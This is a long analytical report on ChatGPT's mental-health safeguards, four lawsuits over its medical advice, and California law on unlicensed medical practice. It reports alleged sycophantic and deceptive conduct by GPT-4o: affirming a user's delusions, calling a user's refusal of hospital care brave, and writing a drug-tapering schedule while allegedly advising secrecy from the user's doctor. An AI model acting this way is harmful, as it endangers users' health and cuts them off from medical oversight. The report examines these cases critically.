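OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that began rolling out on 7 May 2026. An adult user can name one other adult as their trusted contact, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then aims to review the case within an hour. If they agree that it is serious, the contact gets a short message with the general reason for concern and no details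 from the chat.

A patient with bipolar disorder could benefit from choosing, while he is well, someone to be notified if he becomes ill. But Trusted Contact responds only to self-harm, so a manic user who has stopped sleeping and feels elated would not trigger it.

A week later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries" to address risk that emerges gradually. A specially trained model writes these short, factual notes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If somebody mentions suicide in one chat and asks an innocent-looking question in another, ChatGPT can use the note to connect the two.

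In OpenAI's internal tests, safe replies in long single conversations "improved by 50%" for suicide and self-harm. With GPT-5.5 Instant, they improved by 39% when risks were spread across several conversations. The company did not give the starting rates. The summaries, which covered only self-harm and harm to others, scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives results from the company's long conversations with simulated users, as the share of messages that complied with policy:

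| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 81.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 100% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 100% | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% |

Mental health scores rose sharply after GPT-5.1, but three models in a row have scored about 100%, so the test has become too easy to reveal much about the failures that remain. On self-harm, the two latest models scored lower than GPT-5.2. In *GPT 5.5*, a post on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz found no improvement on the same kinds of measure for the larger GPT-5.5 model. He objected that they record only whether the model broke OpenAI's policy, since a reply can comply with the policy without helping the person reading it.

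In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was much better than earlier models at detecting implicit signs of self-harm or violence, where no single message makes the risk clear. It tested Astra with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations and appears to have developed from the summaries.

### Outside tests in 2026

NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) describes an attempt to find Trusted Contact four months after its launch. The reporter and her editor, both existing users, had never received a notice about it, and a colleague who opened a new account did not get one either. When the reporter asked ChatGPT's voice mode about the feature, it replied that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work with voice and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to a user who types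 about suicidal thoughts. The company also said adoption was "good" but gave no figures.

Only a few people ran this informal check, but it exposed a design problem. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, doubted that a prompt from a chatbot would persuade people who believe they are a burden to others.

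In October, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" after its testing found failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). ChatGPT for Teens has OpenAI's strictest protections, but the verdict does not show how the adult version would have performed.

Neither the Mount Sinai study of ChatGPT Health nor the psychiatric triage test by Weilnhammer and colleagues followed users over weeks or repeated OpenAI's October 2025 comparison.

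### Missing a crisis and giving treatment advice

ChatGPT might miss that a user is in crisis, or it might give treatment advice to a user who still seems well. OpenAI's safeguards mostly address missed crises. Helpline referrals, routing, the October training, Trusted Contact and safety summaries all depend on signs of distress or danger in the conversation.

A man who has been stable for two years and calmly asks whether he still needs his mood stabiliser shows no such sign. If ChatGPT agrees that he can stop, those safeguards will probably do nothing. He may not relapse until weeks later, and although ChatGPT might then recognise the crisis and send him to a doctor, he would already have acted on the advice. OpenAI's mental health test from October 2025 covers conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, so the score of 92% doesn't measure how the model answers a calm patient.

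Whether he gets bad treatment advice depends more on how the model normally behaves. Undoing the April update reduced ChatGPT's tendency to agree with him, and retiring GPT-4o probably did too. The behaviour OpenAI promised for high-stakes decisions would help if it extends to medication. Otherwise he has to rely on the Model Spec's rule on regulated advice and on the medical training that OpenAI measures with HealthBench. Break reminders don't directly address either failure, although they might slow a user's growing dependence.

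The failures overlap when the wish to stop a drug is a symptom. People who are becoming manic often feel too well to need treatment. Signs of mania are a strong reason for ChatGPT not to support a decision to stop, if it detects them. By OpenAI's own account, it might well have missed them before 3 October 2025. After that date it should have detected them more often, provided they appeared in the conversation. The reports on Rosenthal's suit don't indicate how he came across when he asked about his mood stabiliser.

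### What was in place, and when

The safeguards listed for each period in the table also apply to the periods below it. OpenAI did not give start dates for helpline referrals or automatic blocking, which it described in August 2025 as existing features.

| Date of conversation | Main models | Change in safeguards | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to 23 April 2025 | GPT-4o from May 2024 | Training to refuse self-harm instructions | No release test for sycophancy |
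| 24 to 28 April 2025 | GPT-4o with the faulty update | None until the rollback began | Encouraged impulsive actions |
| 29 April to 3 August 2025 | Earlier version of GPT-4o | Rollback complete; sycophancy tests promised for later releases | Could miss delusion and dependence |
| 4 August to 2 October 2025 | GPT-5 from August; GPT-4o for paying users | Break reminders; routing announced on 2 September | Might not recognise mania; weaker in long conversations |
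| 3 October to 11 November 2025 | Updated GPT-5; GPT-4o for paying users | Training on mania, psychosis and emotional reliance; routing in use by 27 October | Depended on visible signs of distress |
| 12 November 2025 to 12 February 2026 | GPT-5.1, then GPT-5.2; GPT-4o for paying users | No major addition | GPT-5.1 Instant slightly worse than the October model on difficult tests |
| 13 February to 6 May 2026 | GPT-5.2, then GPT-5.3 | GPT-4o gone from ChatGPT | No alert to an adult user's friends or family |
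| 7 May to 2 September 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant until August | Trusted Contact from 7 May; safety summaries by 14 May | Neither covered mania without a risk of self-harm or violence |
| From 3 September 2026 | Newer models, including GPT-6 Astra | Better recognition of implicit warning signs | Reported gains limited to self-harm and violence |

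## Other lawsuits over ChatGPT's medical advice

Between May and October 2026, four other users or their families sued OpenAI in San Francisco's state court over ChatGPT's responses to illness or drug use. Two of the users died and two nearly died. All four suits concern GPT-4o. They describe the conversations in far more detail than the reports on Rosenthal do, but their allegations are unproven and are not evidence of what ChatGPT told him.

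Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group, brought three of the suits with the Social Media Victims Law Center. Its complaints for Michael Lines and Scott Winters share long passages alleging that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to release, so their agreement on that point is little extra evidence for it. The chat logs they quote are separate evidence for each man, although the lawyers chose the extracts.

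### Sam Nelson's overdose

Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott sued OpenAI on 12 May 2026 over the death of their son Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student. He began using ChatGPT in 2023 for homework and computer problems, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), and later asked it about drugs. ChatGPT refused to help at first. His parents allege that this changed in 2024 with an updated model, and that GPT-4o regularly "assisted him to choose his next drug" based on the experience he wanted. They say it also offered to make playlists to set his mood and suggested increasingly dangerous amounts and mixtures.

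Nelson died on 31 May 2025. ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death* reports that ChatGPT allegedly advised him that day to take a second drug for nausea caused by the first. Tech Justice Law's press release, *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, adds that ChatGPT suggested a lethal dose without being asked, missed the physical signs that he was dying and didn't tell him to get medical help.

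The press release also lists alcohol among the substances that killed him, but does not allege that ChatGPT recommended drinking. OpenAI could argue that he would have survived without the alcohol. His parents could reply that any pharmacist would have asked what else he had taken before suggesting another drug.

Bloomberg Law quotes the parents' lawyers as arguing that such "personally-tailored" medical advice "ran contrary to OpenAI's own safety metrics", but the article does not identify the metrics. HealthBench is an obvious candidate, but OpenAI released it only in the month Nelson died. A metric is also not a rule, because a poor score shows a model's weakness but does not forbid the company to release it. The metrics may be more useful as evidence of what OpenAI knew, since GPT-4o did badly on HealthBench and OpenAI kept it as ChatGPT's default for about three more months.

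The parents also allege that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence by recommending doses. The claim may be harder to prove for recreational drug use than for treating an illness, though advice on what to take for nausea looks much more like treatment.

The plaintiffs want damages and a court order making OpenAI pause its healthcare products. Their lawyers want ChatGPT Health in particular halted until scientific testing and independent oversight have shown it to be safe. OpenAI announced that product seven months after Nelson died, and pausing it would not stop anyone from asking ordinary ChatGPT about drugs. The lawyers argue that it should be included because OpenAI's business practices have not changed since GPT-4o. That is a claim about the company, and it would need evidence from 2026.

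### Michael Lines and the diagnosis he had disclosed

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI on 1 July 2026, according to Tech Justice Law's case page, *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) states that doctors diagnosed him with bipolar disorder in 2024, and that by that autumn he had told GPT-4o about the diagnosis and his medication and was asking it how to relieve pain and improve his general health.

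He alleges that ChatGPT harmed him through its replies to his delusions rather than through advice about a drug. In February 2025 he had a manic episode on a flight, and the crew diverted the plane. On 1 March he told GPT-4o that he believed he was the "son of man" but worried he was "just in a crazy delusion". GPT-4o replied that doubt was "part of the journey" and described a possible divine calling, but did not suggest seeing a doctor. On 28 March he asked it for help and, he alleges, it did not give him a crisis helpline. He attempted suicide and was unconscious when paramedics found him, but he survived.

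A psychiatrist who knew Lines's diagnosis would have recognised the message of 1 March as a warning sign. Lines's lawyers allege that OpenAI used what he disclosed to build a psychiatric profile and keep him engaged. The chat log can show that he disclosed his diagnosis, but not that OpenAI used it that way. It may not show whether the model still had access to the diagnosis in March, because ChatGPT trims long conversations and carries only some facts from one conversation to the next. Answering both questions would require OpenAI's internal records.

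The lawyers also quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o gave "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies. OpenAI was describing its update of late April 2025, four weeks after the suicide attempt, which Lines had not yet used. His own messages are better evidence for his case, because they suggest that GPT-4o could be dangerously agreeable even before the faulty update. OpenAI later restored roughly that earlier version.

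OpenAI could point out that Lines was already manic on the flight, before most of the exchanges his lawyers quote. That would weaken a claim that ChatGPT started the episode, but not the claim that it made the episode worse.

Lines brings seven claims, mostly for defective design, inadequate warnings and negligence. One is for negligence under California's business code. The complaint's front page does not cite the section of the code, but the same lawyers used a similar heading three weeks later for Winters's licensing claim. Lines seeks damages and an order for "reasonable safeguards" to protect other users.

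### Scott Winters and the missed blood clots

Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor, began using GPT-4o in June 2024, mostly for questions about geography, politics and the Bible. He had been ill since 2022 and felt that doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms. Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, which is his complaint of 21 July 2026, describes his conversations about his health until July 2025.

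That June he started having dizzy spells, one of which forced him to abandon a sermon on the 8th. The emergency staff who examined him said he appeared stable. ChatGPT told him that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and drew up a recovery plan that kept him in a recliner. It recommended one antidepressant over others, approved combining it with a second, and gave little warning about side effects. On 10 June he was too dizzy to stand. He sent ChatGPT a photograph taken from the floor, and it explained how to scoot back to his chair.

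When he told ChatGPT that members of his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". On 13 July, he called 911 with chest pain and shortness of breath, hours after ChatGPT had told him that tenderness in his groin was not dangerous. Doctors found massive clots in both lungs. He spent time in critical care and then needed help standing, eating and dressing.

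The complaint contains two accounts of how ChatGPT harmed him, and both could be true. His doctors concluded that the clots developed because he was not moving, which would make the recliner plan a cause. They also thought that smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness, in which case he was already ill when ChatGPT diagnosed him, and it harmed him by delaying his treatment. OpenAI will probably cite the emergency staff's assessment of 8 June, but the staff examined him once, while ChatGPT kept reassuring him for five weeks as he got worse.

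### How the advice to see a doctor dropped away

In October 2024 Winters asked ChatGPT why his thigh kept going numb. It listed possible causes, explained when he should seek care and told him to consult a healthcare provider. In February 2025 he asked about the result of a prostate blood test. ChatGPT interpreted the result, asked whether it was his and offered to help with a treatment plan, including medication, without telling him to see a doctor. By 4 March it was giving him a daily schedule for taking two supplements.

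Winters's lawyers write that ChatGPT gave fewer disclaimers the more he used it, until the disclaimers "disappeared". A graph in the complaint plots his usage over time and marks when he asked for personal advice, when ChatGPT encouraged him to rely on it, and when it gave disclaimers about healthcare professionals.

The complaint itself suggests that "disappeared" is too strong. In June 2025 ChatGPT mentioned in passing that he could discuss his symptoms with a neurologist, and later that certain drugs might help "with a skilled provider". But right after the second remark, it told him that he could probably recover without medication and was already doing "90%" of what a specialist clinic would recommend. Mentioning a doctor is of very little use if the rest of the reply explains why the patient doesn't need one. Yet the mention would arguably have met the Model Spec's requirement to recommend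 a professional, and a HealthBench grader could have awarded points for it.

The lawyers blame long interactions and a design that rewards engagement. OpenAI has admitted that safety training can degrade in long conversations, which gives them some support. However, the October and February exchanges were four months apart and may well have been in separate chats. ChatGPT's memory could also explain the change, as could the updates OpenAI made to GPT-4o in between. To distinguish between these explanations, someone would have to count the disclaimers in the full log and compare the counts by chat length, stored memories and model version.

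### How Winters pleads unlicensed practice

Winters's lawyers use California's licensing law mainly to prove negligence. Section 2052 of the state's Business and Professions Code prohibits practising medicine without a certificate. Under another statute, section 669 of the Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if four things are true:

- the defendant broke a law
- breaking it caused the injury
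- the law was meant to prevent injuries of that kind
- the injured person was someone the law was meant to protect

If Winters establishes all four, OpenAI would have to prove that it took due care. This would help him considerably, because he cannot see how the company trained its model. But he must first persuade the court that ChatGPT's replies amounted to practising medicine and that OpenAI is responsible for that.

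As an alternative, the lawyers cite section 4999.9 of the code, which bars AI systems from implying that a licensed human is providing care. This argument looks weak. The section took effect in January 2026, nearly six months after Winters's embolism, and the complaint gives that date but doesn't explain how the section could cover conversations in 2025. The examples also fit poorly, since they show ChatGPT writing with a doctor's confidence rather than presenting itself as a doctor. Nelson's parents rely on a similar provision and appear to have the same problem with dates.

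The lawyers again cite section 2052 under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws. They also allege unlicensed practice of psychology, arguing that ChatGPT used open-ended questions and "clinical empathy" to change how Winters felt and behaved.

Parts of the complaint are carelessly drafted. California exempts some unlicensed practitioners from its rules, and the lawyers need to show that OpenAI doesn't qualify. One condition they quote is that the practitioner doesn't recommend stopping prescribed drugs. They write that the defendants "did not" do this, which, read literally, helps OpenAI. They also ask for damages as the "successors-in-interest" of a dead person, although Winters is alive. They can correct these errors, but the condition on prescribed drugs could matter more in Rosenthal's case, because he says ChatGPT supported him in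 stopping one.

The lawyers read the October 2025 clause in OpenAI's usage policies broadly, as barring users from receiving personalised medical advice without a professional's involvement. They present the clause as a late response to a known danger, although OpenAI had restricted medical advice since 2023.

### What Winters wants changed

Winters seeks damages and asks the court to order OpenAI to destroy GPT-4o or stop offering it, and to pause its consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe. He also wants ChatGPT to refuse all questions about diagnosis and treatment, with no way around the refusal, and to end a conversation automatically when a user needs immediate medical help.

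His lawyers argue that this is feasible because ChatGPT already blocks requests for copyrighted song lyrics and film scripts. The comparison shows that OpenAI can build firm refusals, but recognising a request for lyrics is much easier than deciding which health questions are about treatment.

A total refusal would probably have protected Winters from the recliner plan. It would also have prevented the October 2024 reply, which his lawyers present as the responsible one, and it would forbid the Model Spec's approved reply about dizziness. Ending the conversation in an emergency could be dangerous unless ChatGPT first told the user to call an ambulance. A narrower order would deal more directly with what Winters describes. It would require ChatGPT to send users with worsening symptoms to a doctor and forbid it to argue against going.

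### Bowen Wan's anti-seizure drug

On 27 October 2026, Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu sued OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three related companies over the death of their daughter, Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon in Seattle. Their suit is the closest to Rosenthal's on the issue of stopping a prescribed drug. *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish news report, describes the complaint and the New York Times' review of more than 270,000 messages between Bowen Wan and ChatGPT. She averaged over 1,500 messages a week in 2025, according to *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (The Straits Times, 2026), reprinted from the New York Times.

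Wan had had epilepsy since she was 14, and her medication had reduced her seizures to a few a month. In November 2025 she learned that Amazon would lay her off. She worried that the drug was affecting her speech and would hurt her in job interviews. In January 2026 ChatGPT produced schedules for reducing her dose to zero within weeks. It allegedly told her not to mention the plan at a doctor's appointment later that month. It praised her when she declined a blood test that would have shown how little of the drug she was taking.

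Within days she was describing confusion, gaps in time and episodes like her earlier seizures. ChatGPT told her that these were her brain readjusting. The New York Times counted at least 158 times that she expressed concern. On 11 February she asked about a pain in her head, and ChatGPT told her it wasn't dangerous. She was found dead three days later. The level of the drug in her blood was about a fifth of the lowest therapeutic level. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

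The low drug level and the symptoms that followed the reduction are strong evidence that stopping the drug contributed to Wan's death. OpenAI may still dispute the cause, because people with epilepsy can die this way while taking their medication, and Wan's seizures had never stopped completely. Her epilepsy specialist, Nicholas Poolos, told the New York Times that it would have been malpractice for him to withdraw a drug that was clearly working.

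The allegation of secrecy makes this suit worse for OpenAI than one that alleged only bad advice about drugs. A doctor who knew about the plan could have stopped it, and the blood test could have revealed it. According to Colliander, ChatGPT helped Wan avoid both checks.

Wan's parents' claims include negligence through the unlicensed practice of medicine and psychology, defective design, inadequate warnings and wrongful death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* also reports that they consider the tapering schedule medical practice. Their lawyer, Benjamin Schenk, argues that ChatGPT diagnosed Wan, wrote the schedule dose by dose and adjusted it when she had seizures. Of the four users, only Wan was talking to ChatGPT after California's law on AI and medical credentials took effect, but Colliander does not list that law among the claims.

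The family also argues that OpenAI's rules treat copyright more strictly than medicine. They say ChatGPT must refuse to reproduce protected text, but a user can persuade it to drop the restriction on medical advice. This is only partly true of the October 2025 Model Spec, because users could not lift its general rule on regulated advice, which covers epilepsy drugs.

### Whether a newer model was involved

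Wan's suit concerns GPT-4o. Colliander identifies it as the model she used and notes that OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT the day after she died. The suit is therefore not evidence that GPT-5 or its successors would write such a schedule. OpenAI has replied that the case concerns an older version and that newer models are better at recognising emergencies.

The dates of the conversations weaken that reply. The other three users' conversations in these suits took place before GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. Wan's took place in January and February 2026, after OpenAI had strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards but while it still offered GPT-4o to paying users. Wan's messages are strong evidence that ChatGPT was not yet safe for people who still used GPT-4o, though OpenAI can argue that its current models are safer.

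The reports on Wan do not mention whether ChatGPT ever routed her messages to a more cautious model. Worried but orderly questions about side effects might not have triggered the router, even though her symptoms needed a doctor's attention.

### The state attorneys general

State governments have also sued OpenAI over medical advice, but only as part of a wider case. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice, encouraging delusions, and assisting or failing to discourage violence and suicide. The states share lawyers and their complaints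 share long identical passages, so the eight suits make largely the same argument. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June. The main charge gives the states a different route from the private plaintiffs, because they can try to show that OpenAI misled the public about safety without proving that a chatbot practised medicine.

### The four private suits compared

| Suit | Conversations at issue | Model | Alleged response | Harm | Remedy sought |
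|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner-Scott, 12 May 2026 | 2024 to 31 May 2025 | GPT-4o | Recommended drugs, amounts and mixtures | Fatal overdose | Damages; pause in health products |
| Lines, 1 July 2026 | Autumn 2024 to March 2025 | GPT-4o | Affirmed religious delusions despite knowing his diagnosis | Suicide attempt | Damages; safeguards for users |
| Winters, 21 July 2026 | October 2024 to July 2025 | GPT-4o | Made a wrong diagnosis and discouraged hospital care | Near-fatal blood clots | Damages; refusals on diagnosis and treatment; pause in health products |
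| Wan, 27 October 2026 | January to February 2026 | GPT-4o | Wrote a schedule for stopping an anti-seizure drug and advised secrecy | Death from epilepsy | Not reported |

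## California law on practising medicine without a licence

Rosenthal, Sam Nelson's parents, Scott Winters and Bowen Wan's parents all allege unlicensed practice of medicine, which means diagnosing, treating or prescribing without the licence that state law requires. California's main prohibition is section 2052 of its Business and Professions Code, which Winters cites. The summary of CBS News' report on Rosenthal refers only to "California law", but section 2052 is the most likely candidate. Two newer laws that deal specifically with AI, Assembly Bills 489 and 316, took effect on 1 January 2026, after the conversations that could have led to Rosenthal's hospital stay. No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot or its maker can violate section 2052.

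### Section 2052

Public.Law's text of *Business and Professions Code section 2052* makes it an offence for anyone without a valid medical certificate or other legal authority to practise, or advertise himself as practising, "any system or mode of treating the sick or afflicted in this state", or to diagnose, treat, operate on or prescribe for a physical or mental condition. The word "or" joins the verbs, so diagnosis alone is enough. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that the patient paid, came to harm or got bad advice.

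Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 2038* defines diagnosis very broadly. The definition includes any attempt "by any method, device, or procedure whatsoever" to establish whether a person has a disorder, as well as using a machine to make a diagnosis and telling the person the conclusion. An opinion by the California Attorney General traces the core of this wording to 1951, so the legislature was not thinking of chatbots. But lawmakers evidently meant the definition to be broad, since they felt they had to exempt machines for measuring height and weight.

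Section 2038 does not define treatment or prescription. In an older opinion on physical therapists, the California Attorney General cited a 1926 court decision for the view that medicine consists of at least diagnosis, prescription and treatment.

The maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and imprisonment. Prosecutors can charge the offence as a misdemeanour, with up to a year in jail, or as a felony, with up to three years, according to Shouse Law Group, a California law firm. As a company, OpenAI cannot be jailed, and $10,000 is a trivial sum for it.

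An injunction, a court order to stop, could cost OpenAI much more. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), a state licensing board can ask a superior court for an injunction if the director of consumer affairs approves. For unlicensed medicine, the board would be the Medical Board of California.

Section 2052 was in force throughout 2025. If it applies to chatbots at all, it applies to the conversations Rosenthal describes.

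### AB 489

*Assembly Bill No. 489* (LegiScan, 2025) makes California's existing laws on professional titles enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI that uses those titles in its advertising or "functionality", which would include a chatbot's replies. The act also prohibits terms implying that a licensed human is providing the AI's advice.

Section 2054, one of the existing title laws, makes it a misdemeanour for an unlicensed person to present themselves as a physician (the text is printed in LegalFina's *Section § 2050*). A developer may now be liable if its chatbot calls itself "Dr." But the developer does not violate AB 489 if the chatbot recommends a dose of lithium without implying any credentials, even if the dose is dangerous.

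Licensing boards enforce the act and can seek injunctions. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, but the act sets no fine of its own and does not expressly let patients sue. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) lists modest plans to implement the act, including a newsletter item and work with the consumer affairs department on an enforcement code.

The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* says the act became operative on 1 January 2026. A plaintiff with older conversations, such as Winters, could still argue that the part on titles only clarified existing law and therefore covers those conversations, since a clarification can apply to past events but a new rule normally can't. The Senate committee did write that the bill "clarifies" that title laws cover AI developers. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer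 Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) describes the earlier law as explicitly covering only the misrepresentation of individuals or corporations as medical providers. The bill's official digest also refers to "expanding the scope of existing crimes", which is hard to reconcile with a mere clarification. This question probably doesn't matter for Rosenthal, since no report of his suit mentions ChatGPT using a professional title.

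### Suing for negligence

A patient cannot prosecute OpenAI under section 2052, but he can use the section in a civil suit. One way is through negligence per se, the presumption of carelessness that Winters relies on. Because this is a method of proving negligence, a plaintiff who succeeds can recover ordinary damages, such as hospital bills, lost wages and compensation for suffering.

The jury normally decides two of the four conditions for the presumption: whether the defendant broke the law and whether that caused the injury. The judge decides the other two, which concern the law's purpose.

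A patient should be able to satisfy the judge's part fairly easily, because medical licensing is obviously meant to protect patients from incompetent treatment. Causation is harder to prove, because practising without a licence doesn't by itself injure anyone. In *Brown v. Shyne*, a 1926 case about a chiropractor whose patient became paralysed, New York's highest court held that the lack of a licence was not evidence of negligence. The patient had to prove that the treatment fell below the standard of a qualified practitioner. New York later changed the rule by statute, and the decision never bound California courts, but its reasoning would favour OpenAI.

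If a California court followed it, Rosenthal would have to show that a competent psychiatrist would not have supported his decision to stop the mood stabiliser. That would prove most of an ordinary negligence claim, so section 2052 would add little. It might mainly help him persuade the court to hold OpenAI to a doctor's standard of care instead of a software company's.

### Suing under the Unfair Competition Law

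California's Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practice. The word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff sue over a violation of almost any other law, including section 2052, without proving negligence. However, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice, and cannot recover damages. A court can order the company to stop the practice and return money it took from the plaintiff.

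The refund would be very small. ChatGPT's standard subscription cost $20 a month in 2025, so Rosenthal would have paid OpenAI about $140 if he subscribed from June to December, which no report establishes. His hospital costs might count as lost money and so entitle him to sue, but OpenAI could not refund them because it never received that money.

An injunction would do far more, at least for other users. To get one, he would need to show that the practice was likely to continue, and OpenAI could respond that it has since changed its models. Public prosecutors have more power under the same law because they can seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which could add up to an enormous sum for a product that answers millions of health questions.

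The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) described an earlier suit in which plaintiffs accused OpenAI of effectively practising psychotherapy without a licence, much as Winters's lawyers later did. The firm called the claim "unconventional" and the suit's theories untested.

### AB 316 and the claim that the AI acted alone

Under AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). OpenAI therefore could not use that defence, even though it does not choose each word that ChatGPT writes.

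OpenAI can't blame ChatGPT, but it can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and present evidence that somebody else was at fault. For example, it can point to Rosenthal's own decision or to his illness. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

It is debatable whether AB 316 applies to Rosenthal's lawsuit. The rule governs what a defendant may argue "in an action", so it may apply because he sued in October 2026. OpenAI could reply that California statutes do not normally apply retroactively, and that applying this one would change the legal consequences of what it did in 2025. The dispute may matter little to either side, because under the older rule quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 316, everyone is responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, with no exception for people who work through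 a machine.

AB 316 also leaves the licensing question open. A court could hold OpenAI responsible for the effects of ChatGPT's advice and still find that giving the advice was not practising medicine.

### Whether a chatbot or its maker can practise medicine

Section 2052 applies to a "person", which includes OpenAI, because section 2032 of the code counts corporations as persons, but not ChatGPT. Section 2032 also allows only natural persons to hold a medical licence, so a company can commit the offence but can't get the licence. The Medical Board of California's *Information Pertaining to the Practice of Medicine* quotes a further rule that "corporations and other artificial entities" have no professional rights or powers, where "artificial" refers to legal entities such as companies, not AI.

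Section 2052 also punishes anyone who aids another person's unlicensed practice, but this provision applies poorly to a chatbot. It requires another offender, and neither the software nor a patient asking about his own health is one. The plaintiffs therefore need to show that OpenAI itself diagnosed, treated or prescribed.

OpenAI has good arguments that it did none of these things. A medical encyclopaedia's publisher does not diagnose a reader who recognises his own rash in it, and a search engine does not treat a man who looks up lithium withdrawal. ChatGPT likewise produces text in response to a question, and the reader decides what to do with it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), which has no connection to Scott Winters, a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who needed liver transplants after relying on its mushroom guide.

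The company could add that online symptom checkers have named possible illnesses for years, apparently without prosecution, although section 2038 read literally covers them. Courts are also reluctant to extend a criminal statute to conduct its drafters never imagined. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. These bans suggest that ordinary licensing law did not already prohibit such chatbots, but the evidence is fairly weak because legislatures often spell out a rule they think already exists, as California's Senate committee believed it was doing with AB 489.

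The comparison with a book is much weaker when the advice is about one person and changes with his answers. ChatGPT told Winters that his "careful recliner-based micro-recovery" was buying him a future, according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Winters Complaint* (2026). That sentence depended on what he had reported about his body, so no encyclopaedia could contain it. A search engine sends the reader to pages that other people wrote for the public, whereas ChatGPT writes an answer for that reader. Even the court in the mushroom case suggested that faulty software might deserve different treatment from a book.

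Section 2038 seems to help the plaintiffs because it mentions devices and machines. OpenAI's best reply relies on the same section, which counts taking a person's blood pressure as diagnosis. Yet nobody thinks the maker of a home blood pressure monitor practises medicine. Customers use the monitor on themselves, and OpenAI could argue that its users do the same with ChatGPT.

But a monitor only produces a number, while ChatGPT can name a disorder that would explain the number, ask about other symptoms and suggest a drug. A monitor's maker plays no part in its readings after selling it, whereas OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers and can change how it answers from one day to the next.

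The statute's wording supports the plaintiffs' argument better when ChatGPT tells someone which disorder they have or how to change their dose, and OpenAI's when anyone who asked would get the same answer. Many real conversations fall between these cases, and a judge worried that a broad reading would criminalise every symptom checker in California could well prefer a narrow one.

### The free-speech objection

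ChatGPT's advice is all words, so OpenAI could argue that penalising it would violate the First Amendment. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate, less protected category, but it accepted that states can regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech. A surgeon's incision is clearly conduct, but it is much harder to say whether advice about a tablet is conduct or speech, and the answer could decide the case.

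Justice Byron White distinguished personal from general advice in a separate opinion in *Lowe v. SEC*, a 1985 case about investment newsletters. He wrote that a state may license someone who takes charge of a client's affairs and exercises judgement for that client, but has much less power over someone who publishes views to the general public. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users but answers each one individually. A reply fitted to one patient's diagnosis and dose is closer to what White thought a state could license, though he assumed that the adviser was a human being exercising judgement.

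The judge in an earlier case against Character.AI, whose users create and talk to chatbot characters, rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected chatbot output, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported. She allowed most of the family's claims to proceed. The ruling gives Rosenthal only limited help because it came early in the case and concerned a teenager's death, not medical licensing. OpenAI could also argue that its users have an interest in receiving the information they ask for, an argument that doesn't depend on whether a machine can have free-speech rights.

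The objection is strong when applied to general health information, and it is a good reason to read section 2052 narrowly. It is weaker against a rule limited to individual diagnosis and treatment, which states have licensed for well over a century, even when the doctor only talks.

### Regulators and courts in 2026

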